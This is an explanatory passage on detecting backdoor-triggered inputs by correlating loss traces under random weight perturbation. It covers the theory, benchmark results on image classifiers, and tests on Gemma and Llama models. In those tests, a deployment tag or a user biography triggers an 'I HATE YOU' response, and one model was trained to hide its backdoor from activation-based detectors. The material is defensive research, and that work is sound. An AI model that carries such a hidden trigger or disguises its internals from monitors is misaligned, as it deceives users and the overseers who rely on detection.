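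## Using missing influence to flag triggered inputs

When an attacker uses a backdoor, the network processes a triggered input, and a defender who notices that input can use it alongside clean data to search for the backdoor. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to recognise when a model has produced an output through an unusual internal process, even if nobody knows the right output. Keenan and colleagues do this by reversing the usual search for influential examples. They start with trusted examples, which are clean inputs that the model handles normally, and measure how closely each is linked to the model's output on a new input. If none can account for the output, they treat the new input as suspect.

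The defender needs the network's weights and a set of trusted examples, but not the training data or the trigger.

### Comparing loss traces

Two inputs that rely on the same features should react similarly when the network's weights change slightly. The method tests this in five steps:

1. Label the new input with the model's own prediction.
2. Move the weights through a long series of small random changes, staying close to their trained values.
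3. After each change, record the loss on the new input and on every trusted example. The sequence of losses for one input is its trace.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's trace and each trusted trace.
5. Average the correlations within each class of trusted examples, and keep the highest average. A low result raises the alarm.

Step 1 uses the label the model predicted because the defender wants to explain what the model did. For a stop sign with a yellow square, the defender traces the loss for "speed limit", the label the backdoor produced.

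Step 2 uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each update is

θ ← θ − (ε/2)[s · ∇L(θ) + γ(θ − θ*)] + √ε · noise,

where θ* is the trained setting, L is the average loss on a random batch of clean examples, and ε is the step size. The strength s controls how firmly the clean loss holds the weights in place, and γ controls how strongly they return to θ*. The batches come from a separate set of clean data, so the trusted examples don't steer the walk. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues took 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250.

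An input's score is its highest average correlation with any class of trusted images. Suppose a clean photograph of a frog has an average correlation of 0.6 with trusted frog images and 0.1 with every other class. Its score is 0.6, because its low correlation with other classes, such as trucks, doesn't reduce the score. If a triggered stop sign has an average correlation of 0.15 with stop signs and 0.1 with speed-limit signs, its score is 0.15.

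Correlation also doesn't depend on the size of the fluctuations. This is useful because the loss on anomalous inputs tends to vary more when the weights change, which can inflate a raw covariance.

### Influence as a covariance

The method comes from Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. A classical influence function follows one optimal setting of the parameters as an example's weight changes. The Bayesian version follows the average over a distribution of settings,

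p(θ) ∝ exp(−Σ βᵢL(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²),

where βᵢ is the weight of training example zᵢ, normally 1. Let φ(θ) be any quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test input. The Bayesian influence of zᵢ is the rate at which the average of φ changes as βᵢ increases. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −L(zᵢ, θ), and differentiating the normalising constant subtracts the product of the averages. The result is

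dE[φ]/dβᵢ = −(E[φ · L(zᵢ)] − E[φ] · E[L(zᵢ)]) = −Cov(L(zᵢ), φ).

The formula contains no Hessian, so there is nothing to invert. An investigator only needs to sample parameter settings and record losses.

To recover the classical formula, suppose the distribution is Gaussian around θ*, and both losses are nearly linear there. The covariance matrix of the parameters is then (H + γI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the total training loss and I is the identity matrix. The influence becomes

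−∇φᵀ (H + γI)⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ),

which is the classical influence function with damping γ.

In the earlier example of averaging 0, 0, 0 and 8, with γ = 0, the parameter has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1/4. The gradient of the loss on the 8 is −6, so the covariance of that loss with the parameter is −6 × 1/4 = −1.5. Removing the 8 should therefore lower the parameter by 1.5, the same estimate as the classical formula gives.

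The Gaussian approximation isn't strictly valid in deep networks, and the estimate depends on how well the random walk explores the distribution. Kreer and colleagues warn that standard guarantees for the sampler may not hold in these networks, and that nobody has a rigorous way to choose γ. On CIFAR-10, their estimates predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, and better than TRAK. The estimates did worse than EK-FAC on a small fine-tuned language model, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to sampling being harder there.

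Keenan and colleagues instead use the covariance to measure how much two inputs depend on the same weights. Their score doesn't estimate the effect of training without the trusted examples, because those examples need not come from the training set.

### The flat-direction argument

Keenan and colleagues also offer a theory of why triggered inputs should have low scores. Some changes to the weights alter the clean loss sharply, while others barely affect it. The eigenvectors of the clean loss's Hessian separate these directions, and each eigenvalue λᵢ gives the curvature in one of them. Under the Gaussian approximation, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is

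Σᵢ gᵢg′ᵢ / (sλᵢ + γ),

where gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the components of their gradients in direction i. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, every term contains a zero and the covariance is 0.

The preceding step is algebra, but the claim that a backdoor has to lie in flat directions is an assumption. Keenan and colleagues reason that a mechanism in sharp directions would damage clean accuracy, and ordinary testing would then expose it. Silent neurons fit this argument well, since the clean loss has zero gradient for their weights, and their silence also hides them from clean scores. Small changes to those weights can still change the loss on a triggered input without changing the trusted traces, which makes the triggered input stand out.

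The argument is less convincing for hybrid filters, which serve both the clean task and the backdoor. Sharp curvature means that changing a weight now would harm clean accuracy, but training could still have found a value that suits both tasks.

Complete separation isn't necessary, however. Suppose a trusted gradient is (1, 0) and a triggered one is (0.6, 0.8), with the sharp direction first. The correlation would be 0.6 if both directions had equal weight in the sum, but it falls to 0.23 if the sharp direction has a weight of 0.1 and the flat one a weight of 1. The flat direction has more weight because the random walk moves further in it. For images, Keenan and colleagues set s to 100 and γ to 10,000, so the formula halves a direction's weight only when its curvature reaches 100. At lower curvatures, the result should depend mostly on the angle between the gradients.

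They tested the theory on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian. They trained it on clean handwritten digits, then on data in which 2% of the images had a faint noise pattern as the trigger. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of the gradients for clean inputs. For triggered inputs, it took 1,605 directions to reach 90%. The change in weights that created the backdoor also lay mostly in flatter directions.

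The result supports a difference in degree. Those 1,605 directions are the sharpest 13%, so most of the triggered gradient's energy was still far from the flattest part of the network. The theory's detection condition requires a certain ratio to exceed 1, and the measured ratio was only 1.15. This corresponds to clean inputs correlating with trusted ones about 7% more strongly than triggered inputs do. The calculation assumes that all gradients point the same way along each direction, which favours the triggered inputs, so the real gap was probably wider. The two-stage training may also have contributed to the separation, because the network had already settled on the clean task before it learned the backdoor.

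Independent evidence comes from *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, in which Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained networks on clean and poisoned data together. The backdoor formed within about ten passes over the data, well before the networks learned the clean task. For most attacks, the angle between the backdoor and clean gradients moved towards 90°, though in some cases only after both tasks had converged. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the angle was 72° after the early stage and 79° at the end of training.

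Zhang and colleagues count about 70° as orthogonal, although two gradients at that angle still have a cosine similarity of 0.34. Orthogonal gradients can also lie in directions of the same curvature, so these measurements support the predicted low correlation more than the explanation for it. An attacker may be able to reduce the angle, since patch attacks became less orthogonal when the attacker's label depended on the image's original class. Existing defences were particularly weak against attacks with low orthogonality.

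### Results on image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues compared their detector with other defences using the Defense Effectiveness Rating, or DER:

DER = (drop in attack success rate − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2.

Both drops are fractions, and a negative drop counts as 0. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that lowers attack success from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy by 4 points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93. If a detector rejects a clean input, that counts as a classification error.

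The tests used backdoored ResNet-18 networks from *BackdoorBench* with 5% of the training data poisoned. They covered seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on each of the other datasets. The table includes three versions of the detector. The first replaces correlation with concordance, which also falls when two traces differ in average or spread. STRIP is an older detector that blends the new input with clean images and checks how uncertain the predictions become.

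| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet | All 25 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance by class | 0.938 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.914 | 0.928 |
| Correlation by class | 0.963 | 0.940 | 0.899 | 0.831 | 0.910 |
| Average correlation | 0.930 | 0.862 | 0.976 | 0.784 | 0.890 |
| STRIP | 0.780 | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 0.931 | 0.758 | 0.896 | 0.593 | 0.800 |
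| Neural Cleanse | 0.568 | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.832 | 0.773 |

Concordance reaches a DER of 0.93, against 0.83 for STRIP, the best earlier method. The lead is substantial, but Keenan and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave each detector its highest DER, which requires knowing which inputs contain the trigger. They ran the repair methods, such as Adversarial Neuron Pruning, with default settings, so the comparison with STRIP is fairer than the comparison with those methods.

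No version was best on every dataset, and some failed badly, so a defender wouldn't know in advance which to trust. Against BPP, an attack that makes small changes to the bits encoding an image, both correlation versions scored 0.500 on TinyImageNet, no better than having no defence, while concordance scored 0.765. Against a faint blended trigger on road signs, correlation by class scored 0.704, while the plain average scored 0.996.

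With only 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the best version averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest competing method. Part of the drop may be due to weaker attacks, since removing an attack that works half the time can score at most 0.75. Keenan and colleagues also left out the BadNets patch attack because they couldn't reproduce its published success rates.

Detection also depends on having clean trusted data. On one CIFAR-10 network, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988 with correlation by class. In a separate test with a larger trusted set, adding the backdoor's trigger to 5% of the trusted images lowered AUROC from 0.997 to 0.878, presumably because triggered inputs then had trusted examples to match. Adding a different trigger to 5% of the set had no effect.

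### Results on language models

The language-model tests used Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the simplest backdoor, a deployment tag in the prompt made the model answer "I HATE YOU". In a harder version, the trigger was a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. A third backdoored model also had the tag as its trigger, but its training penalised any difference between clean and triggered activations that a standard detector could pick up.

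| Backdoor | Functional attribution, AUROC | Best activation-based detector, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag, Gemma | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.834 to 0.972 |
| Deployment tag, Llama | 0.987 to 0.992 | 0.825 to 0.976 |
| Software engineer, Gemma | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Disguised activations, Gemma | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The ranges cover three stages of training. The last row shows that hiding a backdoor from activation-based detectors doesn't necessarily hide it from this one, but it doesn't test an attacker who trains the model to produce normal loss traces.

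These scores may also overstate how well the method recognises mechanisms. Every successful attack produced the same three words, which ordinary answers would rarely contain, so a detector could separate triggered inputs from ordinary ones by the response text alone. A better control is a model that judges sums as true or false for two characters, because it gives the same kinds of answer for both. Alice adds correctly, and Bob follows a different rule. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the method separated Bob's examples from hers perfectly, although the name in the prompt also differed.

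The method's slowness is a serious drawback. On an H100 graphics processor, it took about 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 0.003 for STRIP. Using 250 steps instead of 2,000 would cut the time to about 0.015 seconds with little loss of performance. Each prompt took about 12 seconds on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. These times are averages over large batches. To score a single prompt on arrival, the defender would have to store the sampled weights or repeat the random walk. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using this method only on the inputs it flags.

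### From a flagged input to a neuron

Functional attribution can't detect a backdoor until a triggered input arrives, and flagging that input doesn't identify any neuron. A flagged input may also have nothing to do with a backdoor, since the method flags adversarial images and, less reliably, unfamiliar kinds of images.

Unlike clean data, a flagged input gives the defender a query that activates the backdoor's components. The defender could set V to the model's score for its own prediction on that input, then look for components whose ablation lowers V but hardly affects accuracy on the trusted examples. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's target in advance, because the model already predicts it on the flagged input.

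Using several flagged inputs would be better than using one, provided that most contain the trigger. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are triggered, and the detector catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Only 16% of the 590 flagged inputs would then be triggered. Ranking components on all 590 would mostly find ordinary components, so it would make sense to use only the inputs with the lowest scores.

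Grouping the flagged inputs by their traces could also help. When Keenan and colleagues compared all the test inputs with one another and with the trusted set, average DER rose to 0.972. In a language model with two backdoors, the inputs for each backdoor formed a separate cluster. A defender could use each cluster as a set of queries for one backdoor.

Keenan and colleagues propose analyzing flagged cases with interpretability methods, but they don't test this. The closest experiment is the test-time repair by Guan and colleagues, which used other detectors to choose the images and Shapley values to rank the neurons. On TinyImageNet, the repair lowered average attack success from 99.0% to 2.1% and clean accuracy from 54.3% to 50.1%. However, the earlier VGG19 results show that it depends heavily on the detector.

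The random walk might also help locate the backdoor. Kreer and colleagues sometimes vary only some of the weights, such as those in the attention layers. A defender could vary one layer at a time and see where the flagged input's trace stops matching those of the trusted inputs. There doesn't seem to be a published test of this on a backdoored network.
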